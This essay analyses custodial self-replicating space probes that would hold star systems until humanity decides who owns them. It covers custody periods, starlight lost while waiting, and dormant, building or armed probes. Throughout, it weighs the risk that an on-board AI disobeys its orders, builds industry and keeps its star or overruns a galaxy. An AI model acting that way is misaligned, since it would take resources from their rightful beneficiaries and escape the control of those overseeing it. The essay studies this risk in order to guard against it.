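# How much custodial space probes should build and defend before ownership is decided

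## What a custodial space probe is and why one would be sent

A custodial space probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that would travel to another star or galaxy and hold it for others until humanity has decided who owns what. Nobody has built one. But a probe could be ready to leave long before governments agree on who owns its destination, and someone would then have to write its orders. On arrival it might wait, start building, or fight off anyone else who arrived. Its commanders could change those orders later, but a radio message, travelling at the speed of light, takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and about two and a half million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. The probe may therefore have to act on its original orders for a very long time.

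The *custodian* is whoever controls the probe and the place it holds on behalf of others. That could be the AI on board, the body that commands it or the state that launched it. The difference matters because an AI can obey a government that betrays those others. The *beneficiaries* are those for whom the custodian holds the place and who may eventually receive it; some may not have been born yet. The *ownership decision* settles who owns or may use the places held. The *custody period* runs from the probe's arrival until it receives instructions based on that decision. A *rival* is any party, from Earth or elsewhere, that tries to take the place before the ownership decision.

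### How a probe could take hold of a star

The probes would copy themselves. Writers call them von Neumann probes, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines. Such a probe would land on an asteroid or small moon, mine it, and turn the material into tools, power plants and more probes, each of which would do the same. Sixty-one doublings would turn one tonne of machinery into roughly the mass of the asteroid belt, though any estimate of how long one doubling would take is a guess.

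The machines would get their power from the star. A *collector swarm*, or Dyson swarm, is a large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and catch a good part of its light. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that the Sun's output is about a billion times the sunlight that falls on Earth, and that minutes or hours of that output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at very close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies outside it. A swarm that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect an hour's worth of the Sun's full output in about six weeks.

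MacAskill's footnote for this passage cites Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which argues that any civilisation able to settle other stars could settle other galaxies too. The paper calculates the energy budget, but it assumes that a small machine would survive the trip and then build an industry from raw rock. Both would require engineering that no one has yet done.

The craft that MacAskill describes would carry an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do more or less any intellectual work, and nanometre-scale general-purpose robots. On arrival they would build an industrial base, including an array of radio telescopes "in order to receive further instructions". He describes this in a single sentence to show how soon settlement could follow advanced AI, not to propose a scheme of custody. But his description contains the outline of one, because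 the machine would build enough to hear from home and then wait for orders.

Signals from many light-years away are faint, so a probe needs a large receiver to detect them. A probe with strict orders to build nothing might never receive the message that releases it. Whoever drafts the orders has to either let the probe build a receiver or ensure that someone at home keeps a very powerful transmitter running.

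### How much there is to reach

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) sets out the physical limits on how far a probe could travel. The expansion of space is accelerating, so some galaxies are already too far away for anything leaving Earth today to reach, even at the speed of light. Ord calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. That makes it about 4.5 per cent of the observable universe by volume, which agrees with Ord's statement that we could ever affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now in view.

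That small share still contains an enormous number of stars. *A Map of the Universe*, a study of cosmic distances, estimates that our radio signals will ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Probes would reach fewer because they travel more slowly than light. A probe that left at half the speed of light and coasted could cover at most half the distance, and so at most an eighth of the volume.

The sphere is also shrinking. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years even the nearest neighbouring group of galaxies will be out of reach, leaving only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group. These limits assume the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that the model isn't settled, and that the limits might not hold without accelerating expansion.

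### The case for launching first and deciding later

One reason to send probes before settling ownership is that waiting reduces how much they can reach, but on its own this is a weak reason for haste. The edge of Ord's sphere moves inward by about one light-year a year relative to the galaxies. A thousand-year delay would therefore lose more than 300 trillion stars, but only about two parts in ten million of the sphere's volume. A society that expected to decide badly today but well after a thousand years of thought should accept that loss.

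A better reason to send a custodial probe is that it could occupy a star system before a rival did, without giving ownership to anyone. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not, though he isn't confident, that star systems are *defence-dominant*, meaning that holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it. If so, whoever arrives first may keep the system indefinitely. A finders-keepers rule would then let the groups that were strongest when settlement began keep their power permanently, and an auction would do the same for the richest. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the closing essay of the same series, MacAskill judges it reasonably likely that the world will drift into "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it. One party's restraint would then do little good unless the others also held back.

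Neither reason settles who should get it, and there are good grounds for not choosing yet. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a member of the research group Forethought, argues that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they might have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. The essay adds that moral theories which look similar can disagree sharply about what to do with a galaxy. Totalism, a theory of population ethics, adds up everyone's welfare, so it might favour vast numbers of barely happy minds. A critical-level theory counts only welfare above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall, so it could rate the same galaxy as worse than an empty one.

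The practical questions are just as open, and MacAskill says he has no good answers to them. He asks whether space resources should be divided equally among all people and, if so, whether that includes future generations and digital minds. He also asks how much should be left as a nature reserve and how much should be governed collectively.

Together, these considerations favor sending a probe fairly soon, but without letting the launch decide anything. MacAskill and *For A Deep Reflection* instead favor holding back expansion. The closest view is that of a reader who replied to the essay and preferred moral reflection "in parallel with expansion", partly because humanity might die out while it deliberated, and partly because long chains of reasoning go wrong when nobody checks them against experience. A custodial probe is a compromise between the two positions, because it lets humanity extend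 its reach now and put off using what it reaches.

The weak point is that if a first arrival can keep a star for good, so can a custodian. A launch meant to keep the question of ownership open could therefore cause *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay in MacAskill's series, takes its definition of the term from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under that definition, an event that sharply narrows the range of likely futures counts as lock-in even if nothing becomes permanent right away.

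### The long reflection and Hanson's objection

The *long reflection* is the idea that humanity should think before it expands. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that once people have made the risk of destroying themselves low, they can take their time deciding what they want before they reshape the universe. MacAskill, in interview remarks collected under the title *Quotes about the long reflection*, presented it as an aim that people with quite different values could share, since each has something to gain from a period of safety and thought.

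Estimates of how long the reflection should last vary widely. Ord suggested centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once mentioned perhaps a million. *For A Deep Reflection* proposes a much shorter period because advanced AI could get through more reflection in a few years than people could in a thousand. These are guesses, but the length matters for custody because a custodian that must wait a decade for the ownership decision is much less dangerous than one that must wait a million years.

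The economist Hanson (2021) objected to the whole plan in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. He argued that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, amounting to a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the reflection might last forever. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* attributes a related criticism to Hanson and Felix Stocker, that making the world safe enough for reflection would first require many of the irreversible decisions the reflection was supposed to consider, including decisions about settling space.

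Only part of this applies to custodial probes. Hanson argues against a freeze on nearly everything, but he allows that people might slow change in a few areas, for limited times, before especially important actions. A hold on the ownership of distant stars could be a limited delay of this kind, since life on Earth would keep changing in the meantime. His point about the veto, however, applies in full. If custody ends only when everybody agrees on who owns what, anyone who likes the custodian's rule has a reason never to agree. Stocker's and Hanson's other point also applies, because launching thousands of self-copying machines is itself a large decision that may be hard to reverse.

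### MacAskill's proposals on claims beyond the solar system

MacAskill suggests a small legal change that could be made now. Any new national or international law on space could make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to own resources there, conditional on international agreement. Alternatively, it could allow such travel only when others have verified that its purpose is scientific. MacAskill credits the idea to Ord in a footnote. In another, he gives an example of a broader limit, which would prevent any single country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output or claiming most of the accessible star systems and galaxies this century. He presents all of these as possibilities he hasn't examined closely, and he expects some ideas on his list to prove misguided.

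A clause that restricts *claims* would let a custodial probe launch but deny its owner title to anything it found, which is roughly what custody requires. A clause that restricts *travel* would keep the probe from launching until states agreed, and would not protect anything from a state that ignored the rule. A clause that allows only scientific missions would probably rule the probe out, even if it carried telescopes, because its job is to hold a place.

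MacAskill also recommends commitments that expire unless someone renews them, for instance after 20 years. His example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. It started under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements began after five years, and these came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped to bring in countries other than the United States. In a footnote, he concedes that parties might spend huge resources competing for influence at each renewal. Distance is another drawback, because news of a renewal takes 30 years to reach a probe 30 light-years away, so a 20-year mandate could expire there before the news arrived.

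### Three levels of permission

A probe's orders can authorize it up to one of three levels. The levels differ in what the probe may do, and the same machine might serve for all three.

| Level | What the probe may do before the ownership decision | What this could preserve | What the custodian gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Arrive, keep itself in repair, watch and listen. It can copy itself and build industry, but has orders to do neither | A foothold, and a place left almost as the probe found it | Presence, and the ability to start building |
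| Building | Also copy itself, mine, and put up energy collectors, which it holds unused | Energy that the star would otherwise radiate away, and a head start for the eventual owners | Industry and a large supply of power |
| Armed | Also use force against rivals | The place itself, if a rival comes | The means to shut out the rightful owners too |

The first level is the *dormant seed*. At the second level, the collectors are held in a kind of *escrow*, an arrangement in which a third party holds something and releases it only when stated conditions are met. At the third level, the probe and any industry it has built together form an *armed custodian*.

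Each step may save more for the beneficiaries, but it also gives the custodian more power to keep it from them. Even the dormant seed is a risk, because only its orders stop it from building. If it disobeyed, though, it would have to grow from almost nothing, and others might notice and respond before it reached full industrial power. The time it would need to get there is its *breakout time*. A probe that has been allowed to surround a star with collectors has a much shorter breakout time, because it has already done most of that growing.

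Hardly anyone has written about this choice directly. MacAskill describes a probe but not what orders it would have about ownership, and Armstrong and Sandberg examine whether a probe could reach its destination. The closest published proposal to an armed custodian is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which develops one sentence from a supplement to *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project. In that proposal, every probe would carry a superintelligent AI that kept a decisive advantage over the colony around it, enforced a short list of rules and accepted changes to them from legitimate authorities.

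That AI would police settlers who had already moved in, not hold the place for owners yet to be chosen. Its designers might also delay the launch until people had agreed on its rules, rather than launching first and deciding later. Forethought adds that the plan's own proposers would probably oppose it without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code.

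## Working out how long a probe must wait and what is lost meanwhile

How much any of the three levels could save depends on how long the probe has to wait for instructions. Suppose it leaves at time 0 and travels a distance *d* at speed *v*, so that it arrives at time *d*/*v*. People at home reach the ownership decision at time *T*, counted from the launch, and send instructions at the speed of light, *c*. These arrive at *T* + *d*/*c*. The custody period is the gap between the two arrivals:

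custody period = *T* − *d*(1/*v* − 1/*c*)

The amount subtracted from *T* is the probe's lag, which is how much later it would arrive than a light signal sent at the same moment. If the lag is longer than *T*, the result is negative, meaning the instructions arrive before the probe and there is no custody period.

*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses the same algebra to work out when settlers should delay a launch to build a faster ship. The later ship arrives first if its extra speed saves more travel time than the delay added. The same condition applies to a radio message, which travels at the maximum possible speed and has a delay of *T*.

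At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a probe falls behind light by about one year for every 99 light-years it travels. The table applies the formula to three distances and two guesses at how long the decision will take. It ignores the expansion of space.

| Destination | Speed | Lag | Custody if the decision takes 1,000 years | Custody if it takes 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby star, 10 light-years | 0.99*c* | 0.1 years | 999.9 years | 999,999.9 years |
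| Far side of the Milky Way, 60,000 light-years | 0.99*c* | 606 years | 394 years | 999,394 years |
| The same star, slower probe | 0.5*c* | 60,000 years | None: instructions arrive 59,000 years early | 940,000 years |
| Distant galaxy, 100 million light-years | 0.99*c* | 1.01 million years | None: instructions arrive about 1.01 million years early | None: instructions arrive about 10,000 years early |

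Probes to the nearest stars wait longest. If the decision takes *T* years, instructions will overtake a probe travelling at 0.99*c* to any destination more than 99 × *T* light-years away. For a decision that took a thousand years, that distance would be 99,000 light-years, so a probe to any star in our galaxy's disc would have to wait, but a probe to Andromeda would not. If the decision took a million years, the distance would be 99 million light-years, and a probe to the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away, would wait about 495,000 years.

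### When the formula gives too short a wait

Instructions that overtake a probe are useful only if the probe can receive them. A message sent a thousand years after launch would catch a probe moving at 0.99*c* about 100,000 years into its flight, with its wavelength stretched about fourteenfold. The probe in *Eternity in six hours* carries a 30-gram machine. To avoid dust, it folds down to a cross-section of one square centimetre for the cruise, which leaves little room for an antenna.

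Alternatively, people at home could keep repeating the message until the probe had arrived and built a receiver. For the galaxy 100 million light-years away, a message that reaches the probe on arrival must leave home 1.01 million years after the launch. So a custody period of zero is possible only if the probe can listen in flight or someone keeps a transmitter running for a million years.

The formula also assumes that people can decide without hearing what the probe has found. They might want a report first, and would need one if, for example, they had agreed to leave alone any star with living things. The report takes *d*/*c* to come home and the instructions take *d*/*c* to go out, so the custody period becomes 2*d*/*c* plus however long people deliberate after reading the report, regardless of the probe's speed. That is only 20 years plus deliberation for the nearby star, but at least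 120,000 years for the far side of the Milky Way and at least 200 million for the distant galaxy. People could avoid this wait by settling rules before launch for the probe to apply to what it finds, but this would leave more to the judgement of the AI on board.

Ord calculates that a probe can travel at most 8.2 billion light-years from us and still send a signal back. That distance is half the radius of the region we can affect, so it encloses about an eighth of the region's volume. A custodial probe in the other seven-eighths might hear from home for a while, but nobody at home could ever learn whether it had obeyed.

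In Ord's units of distance and time, the formula still holds in an expanding universe for any probe that keeps up a constant speed. These units come from a map that grows with the universe and a clock, called conformal time, that slows as the universe grows, so that light always covers the same map distance per tick. Expansion therefore can't change whether the probe or the message arrives first, although it can lengthen the gap between them. Over a trip of 100 million light-years, space grows by about 0.7 per cent, which hardly alters the table. For a galaxy 10 billion light-years away, the lag at 0.99*c* would be roughly 270 million years, rather than the 101 million it would be without expansion. A probe that coasted would fall further behind, because expansion would gradually slow it relative to the galaxies it passed.

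### What a late launch loses

Natural processes can cause losses for the eventual owners before the launch, during the flight and after the probe arrives. The custodian's orders affect only the losses after arrival.

Each year of delay before launch loses about three whole galaxies out of some 20 billion, or one part in five billion. A delay of 100 million years would lose about 2 per cent of them, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent. Ord reckons that a year of delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what people later do in each galaxy by just one part in five billion.

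Speed shows how easily a delay could pay. *Eternity in six hours* calculates how many bright galaxies a coasting probe could reach from Earth:

| Launch speed | Farthest distance | Bright galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million |
| 0.8*c* | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million |
| 0.99*c* | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion |

Engineers who spent 100 million years getting from half the speed of light to 80 per cent of it would lose about 2 per cent of the galaxies to the delay and gain more than six times as many as they started with. (Ord's total of 20 billion is higher partly because he assumes more galaxies in the same volume.)

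A slow probe could also travel farther by stopping on the way to regain speed. Sandberg reports a calculation by Stuart Armstrong in which a probe launched at 0.5*c* gets 86 per cent farther if it does this every billion years, which would multiply the volume within reach by more than six. The probe would have to mine and build at each stop, which a dormant seed's orders forbid. But a signal announcing any ownership decision made within about half a billion years of launch would reach the probe before its first stop, so the ban would matter only for a probe that couldn't receive the signal.

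The galaxies now moving out of reach are some 16.5 billion light-years away. Even a probe travelling at 0.99*c* would arrive there more than 160 million years after a light signal sent at the same time, so a decision made within that period and sent by light signal would overtake the probe. Probes sent to nearby stars would wait longest for a decision, but launching them late loses no territory to expansion, because the stars of our Local Group will stay within reach however late the probes leave. The argument for launching early, before galaxies move out of reach, therefore applies to places where a probe would have little or no waiting to do.

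These rates and limits assume the standard model of cosmology. According to Ord, measurements fit that model to within about 10 per cent on the relevant parameter. The acceleration of the universe's expansion might not last, or it might increase. If dark energy, its unknown cause, grew stronger with time, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, stars and atoms, and waiting very long would be a mistake. In either case, the loss of starlight over the next million years would be much the same.

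### Starlight that nobody collects

After arrival, the main natural loss is light. How fast a star uses itself up depends very strongly on its mass. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, uses a standard approximation for the time a star spends burning hydrogen steadily:

lifetime ≈ 10 billion years × (mass of the Sun ÷ mass of the star)^2.5

A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so it gives off about one part in ten billion of its lifetime output each year. A star of ten solar masses lasts only about 32 million years, so it gives off one part in 32 million each year. A red dwarf with a fifth of the Sun's mass could last about 560 billion years, so the fraction it gives off in a year is negligible.

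One part in ten billion is still a lot of energy by present standards. Ord puts the power humanity controls at about 12 trillion watts. The Sun gives off enough energy in one second to supply that for about a million years.

Multiplying the yearly rates by the custody periods gives the share of a star's lifetime output that would go uncollected if a probe at 0.99*c* stayed dormant. None of the nearest stars has ten solar masses, so the table gives the figure for a star of that mass only at the far side of the galaxy.

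| Destination | Time taken to decide | Custody period | Loss at a Sun-like star | Loss at a star of ten solar masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years | 1,000 years | 999.9 years | 1 part in 10 million | – |
| 10 light-years | 1 million years | 999,999.9 years | 1 part in 10,000 | – |
| 60,000 light-years | 1,000 years | 394 years | 1 part in 25 million | 1 part in 80,000 |
| 60,000 light-years | 1 million years | 999,394 years | 1 part in 10,000 | About 3 per cent |

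The time needed to build a collector swarm doesn't affect how much is lost by waiting. A probe that starts building on arrival and one that starts on release need the same number of years to finish, so the second finishes later by exactly the custody period. The table assumes that a swarm could store all the light it caught. If it could store only half, building on arrival would save half as much.

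The flight often wastes more than the wait, and no order to the custodian can recover what is lost in flight. A probe at 0.99*c* needs about 60,600 years to reach the far side of our galaxy, more than 150 times the 394 years it would then wait for a thousand-year decision. While a probe travels to the galaxy 100 million light-years away, a Sun-like star there would burn through 1 per cent of its life.

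A galaxy also loses matter in ways that collectors wouldn't prevent. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that about 2.5 per cent of the material forming new stars ends up in black holes. If a galaxy like ours makes about one solar mass of stars a year, it loses roughly one part in six trillion of its stellar mass this way each year. To prevent this loss, a custodian would have to keep very heavy stars from forming, for instance by seeding gas clouds with dust. This would be a much larger interference than putting collectors around an existing star and would save far less.

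### Galaxies drifting apart

Hooper's main concern is a slower loss, the isolation of the Local Group, expected in about 100 billion years, somewhat sooner than Ord expects it. Anyone who wanted as much energy as possible in one place would have to bring in stars from outside the Local Group before then. Hooper proposes surrounding the stars with collectors and using their own light to propel them there. If all the energy in a Sun-like star's light went into moving the star, it would reach about 1.2 per cent of the speed of light after a billion years. Simply reflecting the light in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so reaching the higher speed would require expelling some of the star's own matter as propellant, and Hooper doesn't explain how to do this.

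On these assumptions, a civilization that spread at a tenth of the speed of light could gather stars from up to about 210 million light-years away. Thirty billion years from now, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise. The best candidates would be stars between 0.2 and 1 solar masses, since heavier ones would burn out on the way and lighter ones are too dim for their light to propel them fast enough.

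The yearly drift is tiny, though. Distances between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together now grow by about one part in 14 billion a year. Over a custody period of 495,000 years, the 50-million-light-year distance to the Virgo cluster would grow by about one part in 29,000. The drift is zero for any star in the Milky Way.

Unused collectors wouldn't prevent even this small loss. Somebody would have to use them to move the star, and a custodian that did so would already have decided much of the star's future. The loss also matters only to owners who want everything in one place, because owners content for each galaxy to use its own resources would lose nothing as the galaxies separated.

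### Lost lives and lost energy

The loss from waiting looks very different when measured by the number of people the stars could have supported. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by not yet having settled the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If the people were simulations running on computers powered by the stars, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second. These estimates rest on guesses about future technology, but Bostrom's argument depends only on the losses being enormous.

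On the lower estimate, one star could support about 100 billion lives of a century each over a thousand years. A swarm held unused until ownership is decided would support none of them, but it could save energy that later owners could use to support people. The benefit of building should therefore be measured as the share of the star's finite energy supply that it can save, which is again one part in ten billion a year.

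Bostrom himself puts safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a small change in the chance of ever settling them matters more than a small change in the date. He concludes that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. A custodian that keeps a star for itself causes roughly the same loss for that star's beneficiaries as a permanent failure would cause for everybody.

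He acknowledges that the answer changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Such a person has a stronger reason to want speed, because people alive today may die before they benefit. But energy stored at a distant star does not help those people while they wait, and a quicker ownership decision would help them more.

Sandberg and colleagues go further and argue that a patient civilization might gain by waiting. To explain why we see no aliens, they suggest that advanced civilizations may be *aestivating*, which means sleeping through the hot season. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature of the surroundings into which the computer releases its waste heat. The coldest natural surroundings are the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and still cooling. In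 about 1.4 trillion years it should reach its minimum temperature, and by then a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today.

The practical gain would probably be far smaller. The same paper suggests that hardware limits might set in at a hundred-millionth of a degree, still leaving a gain of about 270 million times. On either figure, the best time for the owners to use their energy is hundreds of billions of years away, so a million years in custody is negligible by comparison.

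Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this gets the physics of the present universe wrong. A computer can move its disorder into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, such as two bodies at different temperatures, instead of into the background radiation. An engine running between those bodies can power as many erasures now as it could in a trillion years. Waiting for a colder sky helps only once a civilization controls all the matter within its reach and has used up all such differences. Until then, it can compute as much as it likes without losing any of the later gain from waiting.

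I find no reason in the reply's physics to doubt its main point, but its model is admittedly rough.

 Bennett and colleagues concede that a more realistic treatment of the background radiation might undo both arguments, their own included.

The reply rebuts the suggestion that delay is profitable in itself. It also gives a civilization another reason to take control of matter early, even cold, inert matter, because anything it controls can absorb disorder that would otherwise escape into space. A custodian tempted to keep its star would have the same reason to do so. But neither side's argument increases the share of its resources that a star loses as starlight each year.

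That share may be smaller than the table suggests. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its whole life. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole releases about 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, more than 80 times as much. If the eventual owners could use that method, a Sun-like star's lifetime starlight would be little more than 1 per cent of the energy they could get from it, and they would lose about one part in a trillion of that energy by waiting a year. If they couldn't, starlight would be most of the energy available to them from the star, and the figures in the table would hold. Nobody knows which is right, since both methods are far beyond present engineering.

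### Whether natural waste can justify building

Building saves starlight but adds to the risk that the custodian, whether the AI on board or the body that commands it, keeps the star. Suppose that a star's value to its beneficiaries is proportional to the energy they receive, and that they get nothing if the custodian keeps it. Building is then worthwhile only if the share of energy it saves is larger than the chance of betrayal it adds.

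For a Sun-like star 10 light-years away and a decision that takes a thousand years, building would be justified only if it added a risk of less than one in 10 million. If the owners could later use black holes, the limit would be about one in 840 million. For a decision that takes a million years, it would be one in 10,000, counting only starlight. No one can measure the reliability of a machine that doesn't exist that precisely, over periods longer than recorded history. Natural waste is therefore a very weak reason to let a probe build around an ordinary star.

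It may be too pessimistic to assume that the beneficiaries lose everything if a custodian betrays them. A disobedient custodian might still do something worthwhile with the star, or hand over part of it. But even if the beneficiaries lost only a tenth of the value, the limit for the thousand-year case would still be as low as one in a million. They might also decide to leave the star as a nature reserve, a possibility MacAskill raises, in which case they would have lost nothing by not collecting its light.

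A million-year wait loses a noticeable share of a star's lifetime output only for very massive stars, about 3 per cent at ten solar masses and 18 per cent at twenty. Building around these stars before ownership is decided could be worthwhile even if it added a percentage point or two to the risk. But such stars are rare, and many of those now shining would die before the million years were up.

If a veto of the kind Hanson feared blocked the decision for good, a dormant probe could wait until its star burned out, whatever the star's mass. But a Sun-like star takes 100 million years to radiate 1 per cent of its lifetime output. Setting a date after which a default rule took effect would end the deadlock long before that, without giving the custodian any industry.

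If nature were the only threat, there would be little reason for a dormant probe to arrive early at a nearby star. If the decision took a thousand years, a probe bound for a star 10 light-years away could delay its launch by 999.9 years and arrive together with its instructions. The owners would get the star at the same time and in the same condition as if a dormant probe had been there for a thousand years. Having a probe there early is worthwhile if a rival might otherwise arrive first.

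## Sending dormant seeds

A dormant seed is the least that anyone could send to reach a star before a rival. It may not copy itself or build industry, but some of its tasks still involve building. It must brake, find shelter and power, repair itself, listen for instructions, record its arrival and start up on command, possibly after a million years.

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow 2012) comes closest to giving an equipment list, though its probes would explore the galaxy, not hold it. Each would carry surveying and mining robots, and a "slow assembler" that turns the mined material into parts for a factory. With fuel, the load comes to about 10 million tonnes, a figure Barlow takes from an earlier design by Robert Freitas. Even without the fuel, it would be billions of times heavier than the 30-gram machine in *Eternity in six hours*, so nobody knows how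 big a seed would be.

Weight matters because a heavy seed would probably be slow. Barlow assumes one per cent of the speed of light, so a seed would take 1,000 years to reach a star 10 light-years away. If the ownership decision also took 1,000 years, the instructions would arrive only ten years after the seed.

### Arriving and staying alive

A seed needs a lot of equipment to brake, but it doesn't have to build anything. It could carry a rocket, but even a perfect one, which turned its fuel entirely into light, would require a total mass at cruise of about 14 kilograms for every kilogram brought to rest from 0.99*c*. The seed could instead use a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose field drags against the thin gas between the stars. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites an estimate that radio waves from this kind of braking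 are detectable about 1,000 light-years away. The beneficiaries or a rival could then confirm an arrival at a nearby star without relying on the seed's own report.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, expects a probe to choose a large asteroid for its factory, because such a body has weak gravity, no air, plenty of material and fairly steady temperatures. Barlow prefers the moons of an outer planet. A seed that only has to wait could shelter in a much smaller body, and would need little more than a drill to shield its electronics from radiation with a few metres of rock.

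Power is harder to provide. The plutonium batteries on today's probes to the outer planets lose half their output about every 88 years, so after 1,000 years they would produce less than a two-thousandth of their original output. Ellery argues that machines could build a nuclear reactor from materials found on the Moon, but a seed that did the same would need mines and furnaces, which are much of the industry its orders forbid. A few solar panels would intrude far less, but they would have to sit outside the shelter, where dust and radiation would wear them out.

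The seed must therefore replace parts. Stored spares might last for a short custody period, but over a million years it would almost certainly have to make its own, and "dormant" would no longer describe it clearly. Kowald observes that a probe able to build telescopes and power stations needs only the right blueprints to build a copy of itself. A seed that can remake all its parts could likewise copy itself, and only its orders prevent it. Designers could leave out the tools for one essential part, such as computer chips, and send a fixed stock instead. That seed would be much less dangerous, but it would stop working once the stock ran out.

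To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a dormant seed must have an annual risk of failure of no more than about one in 10,000, or one in 10 million if it has to last a million years.

### Listening, keeping a record and waking

Barlow's probes have a narrow-beam radio or laser link that works over about 100 light-years, and they relay instructions outward from star to star. A lone seed in another galaxy would have no relays. At the distance of Andromeda, a signal is about 600 million times fainter than at 100 light-years, so the receiver is probably the largest thing a dormant seed would have to build.

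A seed that listened on an agreed schedule could save power by sleeping in between. In Barlow's scheme, the nearest colonies ask Earth every 100 years whether to continue, and if 1,000 years pass without a yes, they shut the project down. This works because those colonies lie within about 20 light-years. A seed 60,000 light-years away would wait 120,000 years for its answer, so a 1,000-year limit would run out first. A dormant seed could follow a simpler rule and stay asleep unless it receives a message it can prove genuine. But if humanity died out or lost interest, the seed would go on holding its star even though no one was going to claim it.

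To record its arrival, a seed needs a clock, cameras, memory and a transmitter. People deciding who owns the star may want to know who came first. They will also want a survey of the system as the seed found it, so that later inspectors can check the system against it and see whether the seed had been building. A rival that captured the seed could alter a record kept only on board, so the seed should send a copy home at once. It should also keep several copies and compare them regularly, because memory decays.

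Designers can test waking less than any other function. An assembler that has stood idle for 100,000 years may have failed without anyone knowing, and the only real test is to make something with it. Regularly making spare parts would both test and maintain it. Barlow allows 1,000 years between a probe's arrival and the departure of the first new probes from its factory, though a more advanced AI might be far quicker. The true delay is roughly how long the owners would wait for industry after release, and also roughly the breakout time of a seed that disobeyed.

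A seed ordered to build nothing would therefore not survive. A workable order has to permit a burrow, some panels, a receiver and a workshop, and limit the size of each.

### What it costs to carry orders

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a seed carrying orders for later would be only negligibly slower to spread than one built only to spread. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill the stars with happy lives, while the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both need probes with a capable AI and a huge technical library, perhaps many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Directives for later use might add one part in a billion to that data, and the data would be a small part of a craft that also carries engines, fuel and shielding.

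Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. While the pure spreader covered 10 billion light-years, the other probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days' travel. Chance differences in the dust each probe met would matter more. These numbers are illustrative guesses, but even if he was wrong by a factor of a million, the gap over the same distance would be only 10,000 light-years. He added that the directives need not spell out a final goal. They could just tell the probe to obey orders sent after it, as a custodian's directives would.

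This shows that probes lose almost nothing by carrying orders, but it doesn't show that they lose nothing by obeying an order to go dormant. Shulman's patient civilisation copies itself at close to full speed until it has reached the most distant galaxies, and only then turns to its own purposes. A dormant seed stops at its first star, so a rival that arrived later and kept copying could take every other star in the galaxy.

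### One seed per galaxy or one per star

A galaxy like ours is about 100,000 light-years across, so a single seed that waited for release before copying itself could need another 100,000 years to reach the farthest stars. The obvious remedy is to let the seed copy itself to every star first and then make all the copies dormant, which would let the owners start everywhere at once.

That head start can't be longer than the custody period. In the galaxy 100 million light-years away, copying before release would gain nothing, because there would be no custody period even if the decision took a million years. Where custody lasts long enough, copying first would gain 100,000 years of starlight, about one part in 100,000 of a Sun-like star's lifetime output. By the test applied to collectors, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than one in 100,000 to the chance of losing the galaxy.

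One objection is that the galaxy would have about 400 billion custodians instead of one, based on Barlow's figure for one factory at every star. Another is that the seeds would become dormant only after a long period of mining and manufacturing.

How much the number of seeds matters depends on how much a disobedient seed could take. Suppose each seed has one chance in a million of disobeying. If it could take only its own star, the expected loss would be a millionth of the galaxy, the same as for a single seed that could take everything, but the outcome would be much more predictable. If any one seed could overrun the galaxy, and faults struck independently, each seed's risk would have to be less than one in 40 trillion to keep the total risk below 1 per cent. Faults may not be independent, because a flaw in shared software could wake every seed. The loss would then be total, and the number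 of seeds would hardly matter.

An overrun looks more likely to me than a contained failure, since the neighbours of a disobedient seed would be asleep and unarmed.

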